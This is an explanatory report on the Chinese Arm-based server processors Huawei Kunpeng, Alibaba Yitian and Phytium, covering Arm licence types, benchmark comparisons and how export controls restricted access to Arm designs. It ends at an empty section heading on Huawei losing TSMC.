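# Chinese Arm-based server processors: Huawei Kunpeng, Alibaba Yitian and Phytium

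## What an Arm licence gives a maker of server processors

Three Chinese companies design data-centre server processors based on technology from Arm, a chip-design firm in Cambridge, England. Huawei, the telecoms-equipment maker, designs the Kunpeng line. T-Head, the chip unit of the internet company Alibaba, designs the Yitian line for Alibaba's cloud. Phytium, a chip company in Tianjin, designs processors that other firms build into servers and desktop computers.

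Arm owns an instruction set, the commands that a processor can execute, and licenses it to other companies along with ready-made processor designs. For decades most servers ran on chips from the American firms Intel and AMD, whose instruction set is hard for an outsider to license. Arm's willingness to license has led to the claim that its licences make it easier for China to become self-sufficient in computing. Whether that is right depends first on what a licence contains.

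### Server CPUs and AI accelerators

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as hosting a website or keeping a bank's records. Its central processing unit, or CPU, runs the operating system and ordinary programs. A server CPU differs from a laptop CPU mainly in scale. It has dozens or hundreds of cores, each a processing unit that can run its own task, and it connects to far more memory.

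An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or Huawei's Ascend, has a narrower purpose than a CPU. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications on big grids of numbers, and an accelerator has thousands of small circuits that do this arithmetic in parallel. It is badly suited to running an operating system, so a CPU in the same machine, called the host CPU, loads the data, starts each batch of arithmetic and handles storage and network traffic.

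According to Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, every AI system needs a CPU, which either handles the whole job or works with an accelerator. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said customers use Arm's server cores "to orchestrate massive clusters" of accelerators, as quoted in Futurum Group's *Arm Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight AI-Driven Royalty Momentum*. Arm sells CPU designs and so has an interest in promoting CPUs, but AI agents have made its argument somewhat stronger, because they carry out tasks by running other software, which mostly runs on CPUs. 郑's *Arm把战线推向x86腹地*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of CPUs for agent work will rise from 1.6 million in 2025 to 27 million in 2028.

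### Instruction sets and the hold of x86

Programmers usually write in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates their code into the commands of one instruction set. An Arm processor cannot run a program compiled for Intel's chips unless somebody recompiles it or runs it through translation software, which makes it run slower. Recompiling may take an afternoon, but checking that a large database still behaves as it did takes much longer. A customer who bought the program without its source code has to wait for the seller to do this work. The software that server buyers already use therefore makes it hard for them to switch instruction sets.

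Intel and AMD have profited from the tie between software and instruction sets. Their instruction set, x86, dates from a 1978 Intel chip and spread with the personal computer. It spread to servers when cheap machines with PC-style parts displaced the expensive ones of the 1990s. Software firms wrote for x86 because customers had x86 servers, and customers kept buying x86 servers because they ran the software. Intel and AMD seldom license x86 to anyone else, so a newcomer has usually had to choose another instruction set and persuade software firms to support it.

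Arm came to servers from phones, nearly all of which use its technology. The large cloud companies gave it an opportunity because they control much of their own software and can recompile it themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all designed Arm server CPUs for their own data centres. According to 郑, JPMorgan estimates Arm's share of the server CPU market at about 22% in 2025 and expects it to reach 43% in 2028.

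Outside the cloud, some software is still tied to particular processor architectures. Ami Badani, Arm's chief marketing officer, gave 郑 the example of the business-software firm SAP. Part of SAP's cloud business already runs on Amazon's Arm servers, but many of the systems on its customers' own premises run on other architectures. An Arm licence therefore gives a Chinese firm access to a large and growing stock of software, but by no means all the software that Chinese offices and banks use.

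### From instruction set to server

The design of a server CPU begins with an instruction set, which specifies what each command must do, such as add two numbers or fetch an item from memory, but not how the circuits should do it.

Two cores can run the same software but differ greatly in speed and power use because of how engineers design them. Engineers decide how many instructions a core can work on at once, how much data it stores nearby and how it predicts which part of a program will run next.

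The processor maker then has to build a chip around dozens of copies of the core. These cores need shared memory caches, connections that keep their data consistent, controllers for the main memory, and links to storage, networks and other processors. Much of a server CPU's performance depends on this work, because even a fast core is idle while it waits for data. Engineers do it with specialised design software, which they must obtain separately.

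Few chip designers own factories, so most send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. This handover is called tape-out. Finally, a computer maker mounts the chip on a circuit board with memory, storage and a power supply, and someone makes sure that the operating system and programs run.

An Arm licence provides only part of what a company needs to make a server processor, and how much it provides depends on the type of licence. An architecture licence gives the licensee the specification of Arm's instruction set and the right to design cores that run it, but the licensee has to supply the core design. Arm describes creating an optimised CPU as very costly and time-consuming, and notes that architecture licensees often license some of its ready-made designs as well.

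A core licence lets a company build a chip around a core that Arm has already designed. Arm's server cores belong to its Neoverse family, in which the N series balances speed against power use and the V series is the fastest. The licensee saves the years it would take to design a new core, but rivals can license the same core, so the licensee has to compete on the rest of the chip, on price or on service.

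| Step | Architecture licence | Core licence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Arm supplies the specification and the right to use it | Arm supplies it as part of the core |
| Core | The licensee designs it | Arm supplies the design |
| Rest of the chip | The licensee designs it | The licensee designs it, or pays Arm for a larger ready-made portion |
| Manufacture | A foundry must make the chip | A foundry must make the chip |
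| Server and software | Computer makers and software firms must do the work | Computer makers and software firms must do the work |

Huawei has used both routes. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Huawei Expands Kunpeng Server CPUs, Plans SMT, SVE For Next Gen*, the Kunpeng 916 used a core based on Arm's Cortex-A72, while its successor, the 920, has a core that Huawei designed itself to run Armv8, then the current version of Arm's instruction set. Huawei said that its core had more execution units than Arm's and predicted more accurately which path a program would take. An architecture licence allows such changes. TSMC manufactured the 920, so Huawei still relied on another company to make the chip.

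Arm has lately taken on more of the work of designing processors itself. It sells "compute subsystems", which are tested blocks that combine cores, connections and other parts. 郑 reports that Arm presented a new one in Shanghai in September 2026, with up to 128 cores on a single piece of silicon. In March 2026 Arm announced its first finished chip, a data-centre processor called the Arm AGI CPU, which it developed with Meta (Arm, 2026). Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户* (2026) reported that Lenovo and ByteDance are customers for it. A Chinese firm that buys this chip gets Arm technology without designing anything. In terms of self-sufficiency, the purchase is an import like any other, even though the chip runs the same instruction set as a Kunpeng.

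### What Arm charges, and what the contract allows

Arm charges a customer a licence fee for access to its technology and later a royalty on each chip the customer ships, either a percentage of the chip's selling price or a fixed sum. Arm says the payments over the life of a licence range from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of dollars. According to heise's *ARM*, royalties brought in $2.6 billion and licence fees $2.3 billion in the financial year to March 2026.

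Server chips are attractive to Arm because it earns a percentage of each chip's price, and server chips are expensive. At an illustrative rate of 5%, Arm would earn $150 from a $3,000 server CPU and $2 from a $40 phone chip. Fees have risen with Armv9, the newer version of the instruction set, according to heise.

Arm licenses its cores in several ways. A customer can license a single design for a fixed fee. Larger companies tend to take Total Access, an annual subscription to a portfolio that can include Arm's most advanced cores, with no further licence fee at tape-out. Flexible Access costs less at the start and suits smaller firms that want to experiment, but it excludes the latest products, and the customer pays for each design used in a final chip. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists 56 Total Access and 329 Flexible Access licences as of the end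 of March 2026.

Arm advertises that its Total Access licence includes the manufacturing rights a customer needs for tape-out. These rights permit the customer to have the chip made, but they do not reserve capacity at a foundry.

Arm grants licences for a limited or an unlimited period, and the difference matters a good deal if relations between Arm and a customer break down. A licence for a single design may give the customer only a few years to put the core into new chips, but the customer can typically keep manufacturing existing designs with no time limit. Arm also treats extensions of the instruction set as separate deliveries, so a customer with rights to one version does not necessarily get rights to the next.

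Arm has shown that it will try to end a licence. In March 2022 it terminated the architecture licence of Nuvia, a start-up that the American chip company Qualcomm had bought, because Nuvia had not obtained Arm's consent to transfer the licence. Arm then sued to make both firms destroy the technology that Nuvia had developed under it. A jury found in December 2024 that Qualcomm's own licence covered some of the technology, and in 2025 the court ruled that Nuvia had not broken its contract with Arm. Arm has appealed. The dispute did not involve China, but it concerned cores designed by the licensee's own engineers under an architecture licence, the type that appears to give a licensee the most independence.

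Chinese customers deal mostly with Arm China, a joint venture that has the right to sublicense Arm's technology in the country and pays Arm a percentage of what it collects. Arm's only stake in the venture is 10% of a company that holds 48.2% of it, and Arm says the venture operates independently. Arm China accounted for $189 million of Arm's revenue, about 15%, in the three months to June 2026.

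### Self-sufficiency and the four premises

Self-sufficiency in processors is the ability to design them, keep making them and use them if foreign suppliers withdraw. It is a matter of degree. If every foreign supplier stopped dealing with China, a company that had bought finished chips from Arm would have only the chips it already owned. A company that had licensed a core could perhaps keep making its current chip, if its manufacturing rights continued and a Chinese foundry could make the design, but it would get no successor from Arm. A company with its own core designers could also start work on a successor, though it would still need the foundry to make it.

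The argument that Arm licences ease the way to self-sufficiency has four premises:

1. **Design.** An Arm licence shortens the road to a competitive server processor.
2. **Continued access.** Foreign companies and governments cannot easily cut off the designs and rights.
3. **Manufacture.** Chinese firms can have the chips made in quantity.
4. **Use.** The chips replace foreign ones in work that matters, including AI.

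The conclusion needs all four, though each may hold more firmly for one company than for another.

Arm tells potential customers that because many of them share the cost of a core, each pays only a fraction of what it would cost to develop one alone. This applies most directly to core licences. An architecture licensee avoids having to invent an instruction set and build up software for it, but still has to pay to develop its own core. Whether the resulting processor is competitive should be judged against what Intel, AMD and other Arm licensees sell at the same time.

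A firm can keep the rights it already holds and still lose access to Arm's future designs. Governments, as well as Arm, could interrupt either. Arm reports that US and British rules require it to obtain export licences before supplying certain high-performance processors to China, and that these licences can be hard to get.

Whether a Chinese firm can get its processors made depends on which foundries will accept its order, how advanced their processes are and how many working chips they can produce. An Arm licence cannot guarantee any of these. Quantity matters because a foundry that can supply one supercomputer may be far from able to supply a national cloud market.

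Sales figures alone cannot establish how the processors are used. A ministry that buys Arm desktops for writing documents has replaced foreign chips, but in undemanding work. In AI systems, a Chinese host CPU may sit beside a Chinese accelerator or an Nvidia GPU. If it sits beside an Nvidia GPU, the system still depends on a foreign supplier for most of its arithmetic.

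## How the three processor lines are designed

Huawei and Phytium now design the cores of their server CPUs themselves, while T-Head built the Yitian 710 around a core from Arm.

| Processor | Year | Cores | Designer of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng 916 | 2017 | 32 | Arm (Cortex-A72) |
| Kunpeng 920 | 2019 | up to 64 | Huawei (TaiShan v110) |
| Kunpeng 920B | 2024 | 80 | Huawei (TaiShan v120) |
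| Kunpeng 950 | 2026 | 96 or 192 | Huawei (LinxiCore) |
| Yitian 710 | 2021 | 128 | Arm (Neoverse N2) |
| Phytium FT-2000+/64 | 2017 | 64 | Phytium (Xiaomi) |
| Phytium S2500 | 2020 | 64 | Phytium (FTC663) |
| Phytium S5000C-E | by 2025 | 80 | Phytium |

### Huawei's move from Arm's cores to its own

Huawei's first server chips used cores that Arm had designed mainly for phones. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) traces the line to the Hi1610 of 2015, which had 16 Cortex-A57 cores. A 32-core version followed in 2016, and the Kunpeng 916 of 2017 used the newer Cortex-A72 core. Through these chips, Huawei's engineers gained practice in designing the parts of a server processor other than the cores.

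In January 2019 Huawei announced the Kunpeng 920, which it said it had designed independently under an Armv8 architecture licence (Huawei, 2019). The chip has up to 64 cores running at 2.6 GHz and eight channels to DDR4 memory, the standard server memory of the time. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process, where the figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology and smaller numbers are newer. Huawei also put two fast network ports on the chip. According to WikiChip Fuse, Huawei developed the server's companion chips too, including the ones that control solid-state drives and manage the machine remotely.

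Chips and Cheese, a site that specialises in processor design, published the most detailed outside test of the 920's core, the TaiShan v110, in *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture*. The site ran the integer programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard benchmark suite, on one core at a time. TaiShan v110 was 22.5% faster than the Cortex-A72. Arm's Neoverse N1, a server core of the same generation on the same 7 nm process, was 52.2% faster than TaiShan v110 and was faster in every individual test.

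Together, these two results make the N1 about 86% faster than the A72, so Huawei's engineers improved on the A72 by roughly a quarter as much as Arm's did. The comparison is slightly unfair to Huawei, because Chips and Cheese tested a 24-core version of the chip in a network card with fairly slow memory, and suspected that one of the runs had gone wrong. But those problems can't explain a gap of 52%. The N1 predicts branches in a program more accurately, and has twice as much of the fast private memory known as level 2 cache, in the same area of silicon.

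One of Huawei's more original ideas, the 920's cache design, also helped less than it might have. Each core can keep its data in the nearest part of the large shared cache, whereas other designs spread data evenly across the cache. A core working alone on a small amount of data gets it in 36 clock cycles, but when two cores use the same data, the wait rises to more than 90 cycles, even if the cores are neighbours. Chips and Cheese concluded that the scheme mostly compensates for slow connections inside the chip.

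Huawei's own figures were much more favorable. It claimed a "SPECint" score of over 930, 25% above the industry benchmark, but did not name the version of the test. That score cannot be compared with later chips' SPEC CPU2017 results, since the Yitian 710 scored only 510 on that version with twice as many cores.

The licence did save Huawei time. Huawei could sell servers with Arm's cores while it learned to design its own, and software for the old chips ran on the new ones. Sunway, a Chinese family of supercomputer processors, has a highly proprietary design instead. *CodegenBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write fast code for different processors, notes that public code repositories hold far more good examples for Kunpeng than for Sunway, because Kunpeng uses Arm's standard instruction set. But the licence did not give Huawei a competitive core. In 2019, a firm that wanted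 the fastest Arm server core would have done better to license the N1.

### The Kunpeng 920B and 950

Huawei's next core took five years to reach the market, a delay that had much to do with US sanctions. Wong and Patel report that the Kunpeng 920B appeared quietly in 2024 with 80 cores and newer DDR5 memory. Its TaiShan v120 cores can each run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, so that one thread can use circuits that the other leaves idle. (A teardown that Zuhair, in *Teardown Reveals Huawei’s Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930*, describes credits another chip with 120 cores, but the four 40-core dies it lists would make 160.)

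In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) announced two Kunpeng 950 models, one with 96 cores and one with 192, both using a new two-thread core called LinxiCore. He planned to introduce them in early 2026. *神州鲲泰“双芯”矩阵发布，国产算力底座进入系统级竞争时代* (陶, 2026) describes one of the first complete machines with the chip, the KunTai R722 K3, which the Chinese server maker 神州鲲泰 (Shenzhou Kuntai) launched in September 2026. The maker claims a 1.4-fold gain in performance and a 2.25-fold gain in memory bandwidth.

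Huawei also calls the Kunpeng 950 the industry's first processor with 3D packaging, which joins pieces of silicon so closely that data travels almost no distance between them. That claim is doubtful, because AMD's EPYC 7773X of 2022 already had extra cache stacked on top of its processor dies. The technique lets Huawei fit more cores and more cache in one package than a single die could hold.

The chip also has two features from Arm's specifications, SVE2 and CCA. SVE2 is a set of vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. On the 950, it speeds up the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. CCA is a scheme for confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The server maker says this encryption does not slow memory access. Arm introduced both features with Armv9, whereas the licence Huawei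 announced in 2019 was for Armv8. Although Huawei designs its own cores, it evidently still follows Arm's updates to the instruction set.

Huawei's UnifiedBus link gives the memory of all connected servers a single set of addresses, so a processor can read another server's memory directly, as it reads its own. Servers normally exchange data as messages over a network, and each message has to be packed, sent and copied into the receiving machine's memory. The server maker says a direct read from another server takes hundreds of nanoseconds. Chips and Cheese measured 96 nanoseconds for the Kunpeng 920's own memory, so remote memory would be slower but still usable for a large database.

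Huawei sells groups of servers joined in this way as SuperPoDs. Xu described one with 16 servers, 32 processors and up to 48 terabytes of memory, and said it ran Huawei's GaussDB database 2.9 times as fast. That gain comes from the database software and the links as well as the processor, so it is a poor measure of a LinxiCore's speed. In September 2026 Huawei announced a version with up to 4,096 nodes and a shared pool of 256 terabytes, according to ZOL's *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* (2026). If a node is one server, each would contribute only 64 gigabytes to the pool, compared with up to 3 terabytes per server in Xu's smaller system.

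Joining many processors efficiently is a sensible strategy for a company that cannot get the best chip manufacturing, and none of the technology for joining them comes from Arm. The strategy also makes Huawei's progress harder to judge from outside, because Huawei and its partners mostly publish figures for whole systems.

### T-Head's Yitian 710

Alibaba set up T-Head in 2018 and had a 128-core server CPU, Yitian, three years later. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New Server Chips to Optimize Cloud Computing Services* (2021) lists Armv9 cores with a top speed of 3.2 GHz, eight channels of DDR5 memory, a 5 nm process and 60 billion transistors. The Kunpeng 920 has about 20 billion. Alibaba said Yitian was the first server processor compatible with Armv9.

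Alibaba's Yitian 710 is based on Arm's Neoverse N2, according to Yang and Li (2024) in *Accelerated LLM inference on Arm Neoverse N2*, an article on Arm's developer site. Alibaba called the chip custom-built, and for some time outsiders could not tell how much of it was custom. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Unveils 128 Core Server CPU* reported that neither Alibaba nor T-Head would say which Arm cores it used. WikiChip Fuse's *Alibaba Open Source XuanTie RISC-V Cores, Introduces In-House Armv9 Server Chip* (2021) described the cores as custom-designed.

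T-Head therefore designed the chip around the licensed core, and may have had Arm's help even with that. WikiChip's *Neoverse N2* lists a new version of Arm's mesh, the grid of connections between cores, among the changes that came with the N2. Even with such help, fitting 128 cores, their caches and the memory controllers into one working processor is difficult. T-Head, a new design unit, announced Yitian two years before Microsoft announced its Cobalt 100, which also has 128 N2 cores.

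### Throughput and speed per core

In June 2022 Alibaba tested a Yitian server with SPECrate, the part of SPEC CPU2017 that measures how much work a processor does when all its cores are busy. The tester runs many copies of the same program at once. The result for each program is the number of copies times a reference time, divided by the time the machine took, and the overall integer score is the geometric mean of ten of these results. Faster cores or more cores can raise the score.

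ServeTheHome's *Arm-based Alibaba Cloud T-Head Yitian 710 Crushes SPECrate2017_int_base* (2022) compared the Yitian 710's published score with those of other single-processor servers. Tom's Hardware's *China-Made 128-Core Arm Chip Takes Overall Performance Lead in Integer Workloads* added an Intel chip to the comparison.

| Processor | Cores | SPECrate integer score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|
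| T-Head Yitian 710 | 128 | 510 | 3.984 |
| AMD EPYC 7773X | 64 | 440 | 6.875 |
| Ampere Altra | 80 | 301 | 3.763 |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8351N | 36 | 266 | 7.389 |

Yitian scored about 510 (128 cores at 3.984 points each), and AMD scored 440 (64 cores at 6.875 points each). Yitian's 16% lead came entirely from having twice as many cores, since each did only 58% as much work as an AMD core.

This follows from the choice of core. Arm's N-series cores are fairly small, so more of them fit on the chip, whereas AMD used more silicon for each core. Yitian also had DDR5 memory, which is newer than the AMD server's DDR4 and helps when 128 programs access data at once.

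The trade suits a cloud company that serves millions of small, separate requests, because it can spread them over all 128 cores and benefit from the higher total. A program that can use only a few cores will usually finish sooner on the AMD chip. Some software firms also charge by the core, which makes many slow cores expensive. The per-core scores are only a rough guide to how fast a single program would run, because busy cores share memory and power, and a core running alone may go faster.

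SPEC (2022), which maintains the benchmark, ruled that the Yitian score of 510 did not comply with its rules and withdrew the figures from the published record. Alibaba had notified SPEC that the system did not meet the requirement of general availability, meaning that customers could obtain it. SPEC did not say that Alibaba had measured wrongly. The score is still decent evidence of what the chip could do when Alibaba ran it, though not of the performance a buyer could get.

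According to SPEC's record of the test, the processor ran at 2.75 GHz, 14% below the 3.2 GHz that Alibaba had advertised. Alibaba's engineers had also set the compiler to produce code for the older Neoverse N1, so the programs may not have made full use of the N2. Alibaba submitted no results for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific programs need, and AMD's chips led those rankings.

Yang and Li later compared Yitian with Intel processors on Alibaba's cloud by running a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, without an AI accelerator. Yitian processed prompts up to 3.2 times as fast as the Intel machines and generated text up to 2.2 times as fast, at a lower hourly price. However, the Yitian machine ran software that Arm had optimised, while the Intel machines ran the standard version. Arm itself measured a speedup of up to 2.7 times in prompt processing from the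 optimisation alone, so it may account for most of the lead.

T-Head is the best evidence that licensing a core speeds up chip development. Within three years of its founding, it used a core licensed from Arm to produce a chip that could compete with AMD's on total throughput. Of the three firms, it also depends most on Arm for its next design, because it has not shown that it can design a competitive Arm core of its own.

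### Phytium's cores and its unclear licence

Phytium has designed its own cores for longer than Huawei. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2015, three years after its founding, it described a chip named Mars with 64 custom Armv8 cores. Merritt (2015), in *China Shakes Up ARM Servers*, called it the most aggressive Arm server processor yet. The chip was very large, at 640 square millimetres, and used an old 28 nm process. According to Feldman (2016), in *Chinese Chipmaker Unveils Speedy 64-Core ARM Processor*, Phytium's products at the time of the conference had only 4 or 16 cores, and the company announced its 64-core FT-2000/64 a year later.

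Phytium probably has an Arm architecture licence, since a core licence would not normally cover cores it designs itself, but the evidence is indirect. The Next Platform inferred from the compatibility of Mars with Armv8 that Phytium was "presumably" a full licensee of the architecture. The length of any such licence and the versions of the instruction set it includes are unknown. Phytium's *飞腾解决方案级认证用户指南*, a guide for firms that want to certify products with its chips, lists the server processors of 2017, 2020 and 2024 as compatible with Armv8. Phytium has apparently stayed with that version while T-Head, and then Huawei, adopted features of Armv9.

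*Characterizing Scalability of Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplications on Phytium FT-2000+ Many-cores* (2019) measured one of the older chips, the improved FT-2000+, which has 64 cores at 2.3 GHz. Its theoretical peak is 588.8 billion double-precision operations a second, or four per core in each clock cycle. The tests multiplied each of 1,008 sparse matrices (large grids of numbers that are mostly zeros) by a vector. This operation is common in scientific programs and needs little arithmetic for each number fetched from memory.

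In sparse-matrix work on the FT-2000+, two threads were on average 1.5 times as fast as one, three were 1.77 times as fast and four only 1.93 times. Each group of four cores shares a 2-megabyte cache, and in this kind of work the cores spend much of their time waiting for data. The result shows how far actual performance can fall below the peak figures that featured heavily in Phytium's early announcements. It does not prove that Phytium's core is bad, because sparse matrices are difficult for any processor to handle efficiently.

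The 2020 S2500 still had 64 cores at 2.0 to 2.2 GHz, but it used a redesigned core, the FTC663, and supported servers with up to eight processors, according to TechRadar's *Beware, AMD*. Phytium later claimed that its FTC870 core, at 3 GHz, matched Arm's Neoverse N2. Notebookcheck's *Phytium claims to match Arm’s Neoverse N2 and Intel's Xeon Platinum 8330* noted that both products in the comparison were already at least two years old. The FTC870 had taken more than two years to develop, and Shilov, in *Chinese Phytium's New CPU Claimed To Rival Arm's Neoverse N2*, doubted whether Phytium could release new CPUs fast enough to keep up.

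Phytium's newer S5000C-E has 80 Phytium-designed cores, DDR5 memory and PCIe 5.0, which provides a fast connection for drives and accelerators. 快科技's *国产CPU首次大规模进入安平行业！飞腾S5000C-E拿下近3000台订单* (2026) reports that computing performance rose by more than 50% over the previous generation, and that a cloud platform built on the chip ranked first in SPEC Cloud IaaS 2018. This ranking measures how a cloud platform of many machines performs and grows under load, which is different from what the similarly named SPECrate test measures. Good software and a large number of servers can raise the score regardless of the speed of each core.

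Arm's instruction set gave Phytium, then a young company, an existing body of software, and Phytium had its first chips on sale within three years. Whether those chips were competitive is much less certain, because the comparisons with foreign cores come mainly from Phytium itself.

### How the chips compare with current rivals

Huawei has caught up in core count. The larger Kunpeng 950 has 192 cores, as many as Amazon's Graviton5 and more than the 132 in Microsoft's Cobalt 200. But the American chips use Arm's Neoverse V3, a large and fast core, and TSMC makes them on a 3 nm process that Huawei cannot use. Core count can also be a poor guide to performance. Wong and Patel give the example of the American firm Ampere, which replaced its licensed N1 cores with its own design and reached 192 cores. The chip arrived late, and by then AMD offered the same number of cores with three to four times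 the performance per core.

Ampere's experience also suggests that Huawei's difficulties with its first core were not unique to China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could all afford to design their own cores, but have built their server CPUs around Arm's. Nvidia used Arm's Neoverse cores for years before switching to its own. Its Grace processor slowed down on large programs because of a limit in the Neoverse V2's branch prediction, and its successor, Vera, has 88 Nvidia-designed cores. A company with enough skill and money can gain from an architecture licence, but for most firms a core licence is the quicker way to get a fast chip.

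Recent research on Kunpeng is of limited help with the comparison. *KScaNN* (2025) presents a method for vector search, which finds the stored items most similar to a query and which AI systems use to look up documents. The paper compares its method running on a Kunpeng 920 with existing methods running on AMD's EPYC 9654, which is one generation newer than the EPYC 7773X. Because both the software and the processor differ, the results cannot isolate the quality of Huawei's core.

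In practice, engineers tune programs for these chips. *KBest* (2025), a vector-search program for Kunpeng, is limited to basic vector instructions that process 128 bits at a time, while Intel and AMD chips offer 256 or 512. Careful programming can recover some of the lost speed for a task as important as search. A customer with hundreds of ordinary business programs is unlikely to rewrite them all, so the speed of the core matters much more to them.

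## Export controls on chip designs and on manufacturing

Export controls have restricted both Chinese firms' access to Arm's designs and the manufacture of their chips, but they have hurt manufacturing far more.

### How the three controls work

The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, even if the sender is outside the US. Such items include American goods and technology, and foreign goods with more than a small share of American content. A committee of officials from several departments decides on the entries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the committee adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

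A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan to a Chinese design may contain no American parts, so the Entity List alone might not stop TSMC from delivering it. The foreign direct product rule extends US export rules to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it and the item is going to a destination or customer that the rule covers. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American machines, so TSMC needs US permission to make a chip for Huawei. The US applies different versions of the rule to different customers, and an organisation can be on the Entity List without falling under any of them.

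The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include the US and Britain but not China, agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civil and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides on licence applications itself. The controls on processors depend mainly on how powerful the design is, whereas the Entity List depends on the customer. A powerful British design can therefore need a British export licence even if it contains no American technology and the customer is an ordinary business.

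### Arm's break with Huawei in 2019

The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Arm halted work with the company within days. Arm was British and owned by Japan's SoftBank, but it also had engineers in the US. An internal memo said that Arm's designs contained "US origin technology", according to TechNode (2019).

Arm had restored ties with Huawei by late September, after a break of about four months. In an October statement, quoted in Engadget's *ARM will continue supplying Huawei with mobile chip designs*, Arm said its lawyers had reviewed Armv8 and its successor and concluded that neither came from the US, so it could support both at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit. An Arm spokeswoman told Reuters that v8 and v9 were "U.K.-origin technologies", RCR Wireless (2019) reported.

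Huawei kept its access after the episode, but Arm both halted and resumed business with it based on its own lawyers' reading of US law. When Arm launched Armv9 in March 2021, it repeated that the architecture was outside US export rules and added that it had informed the relevant US agencies, according to the South China Morning Post. Informing the agencies did not establish that they agreed, and the US could still write a new rule.

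Arm's assurance also had a limited scope. It covered the architectures, but not the ready-made cores that T-Head relies on.

### Huawei's rights to Armv9

Huawei's right to use Armv8 seems fairly secure. Maurice Klaehne, a technology analyst, describes its licence as perpetual. TechNode (2021) argued that an architecture licence gives both Huawei and Phytium some security because it is permanent once Arm has granted it. "Permanent" presumably means that the licence has no end date. A licence can still end in other ways, as Nuvia's did when Arm terminated it.

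It is less clear whether Huawei has licensed Armv9. At the 2021 launch Arm said that it could license the new version to HiSilicon, but a spokeswoman said it was not known whether Huawei had sought a licence. Klaehne quotes Liang Quan, marketing director of Arm China, to support the view that Huawei would have access to Armv9. Both statements show that Arm was willing to license Armv9 to Huawei, but they do not show whether Huawei took a licence.

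The Kunpeng 950 provides better evidence. One of Huawei's partners openly advertises the chip's two Armv9 features, SVE2 and CCA, which would be odd if Huawei had no right to use them. Huawei therefore probably has a licence for Armv9, or at least for these parts of it. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether Huawei can also use Arm's future extensions.

TechNode doubted that a permanent licence would help Huawei much in 2021. By then Huawei could design advanced chips but had lost the foundry that used to make them.

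### The refusal of Neoverse V

T-Head is more exposed to export controls on chip designs, because the Yitian 710 uses a core that Arm designed. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not buy Arm's fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series. Arm seems to have made the decision itself, having concluded that the US and Britain would not approve an export licence because the cores performed too well. Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022) repeats the report, which covers both the V1 and the newer V2, and describes this as the first known case of Arm deciding that it could not export its most advanced designs to China.

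Reports differ on which rule was decisive. People who spoke to the Financial Times pointed to technologies on the Wassenaar lists. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* also cites an American rule of October 2022 against supercomputers that exceed 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion double-precision operations a second, within 41,600 cubic feet. Alibaba wanted the core for cloud servers, which are very different from supercomputers, so the Wassenaar lists look like the better explanation. But a core that suits a cloud server can also be used in a supercomputer, which is why governments control the design.

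The refusal left Alibaba with the slower N-series cores while Amazon was already using the V series. A T-Head engineer told the Financial Times that "the western world sees us as second-class people". Arm said it had a process for finding designs that met its Chinese customers' needs and complied with export rules.

Arm says in its 2026 annual report that it still meets demand in China by licensing cores below the control thresholds. It says that being unable to sell its most powerful cores there has not materially affected its business, but warns that future restrictions could. The subsystem that Arm presented in Shanghai in September 2026 belongs to the N series, so Chinese firms can apparently still get new Arm designs, though not the fastest. T-Head's continued access depends on governments leaving the thresholds unchanged and Arm continuing to design good cores below them.

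### Arm's finished chip in China

A Chinese company that cannot license Arm's fastest type of core can still buy a finished chip that contains it. The Arm AGI CPU, made by TSMC, has 136 Neoverse V3 cores. Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* explains that a core licence would give a Chinese designer advanced know-how, whereas the buyer of a finished chip does not receive the design. Finished chips are subject to separate performance limits, which the AGI CPU meets. *UK chip giant Arm to sell its first in-house chip in China* (Ma, 2026) reports that Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said the chip was eligible for sale in China.

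In July 2026 Arm told shareholders that it had added several customers in the US and China since the chip's launch (Arm, 2026). Worldwide demand for the chip exceeded $2 billion over two financial years, but Arm had secured enough manufacturing capacity to supply only half of that. ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, has since used the chip to launch "sandboxes", closed-off environments in which AI agents can run programs without endangering other systems. According to Caixin's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户 智能体时代CPU格局如何变化？* (2026), Arm gave no details of its deals with Volcano Engine and Lenovo, and no timetable, so the size of the deals is unclear.

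Arm CEO Haas thinks the US would struggle to ban sales of CPUs meant for AI. In remarks reported by Cherney in *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*, he argued that CPUs are everywhere and that a regulator would have to find a performance threshold separating those meant for AI from the rest. Haas has an obvious interest in the matter, but the difficulty is real. The US could still block sales to particular companies, as it did with Huawei.

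The current rules let China buy fast Arm processors but make it harder for Chinese firms to build their own. Buying finished chips does less for China's self-sufficiency than licensing chip designs.

### How Huawei lost TSMC

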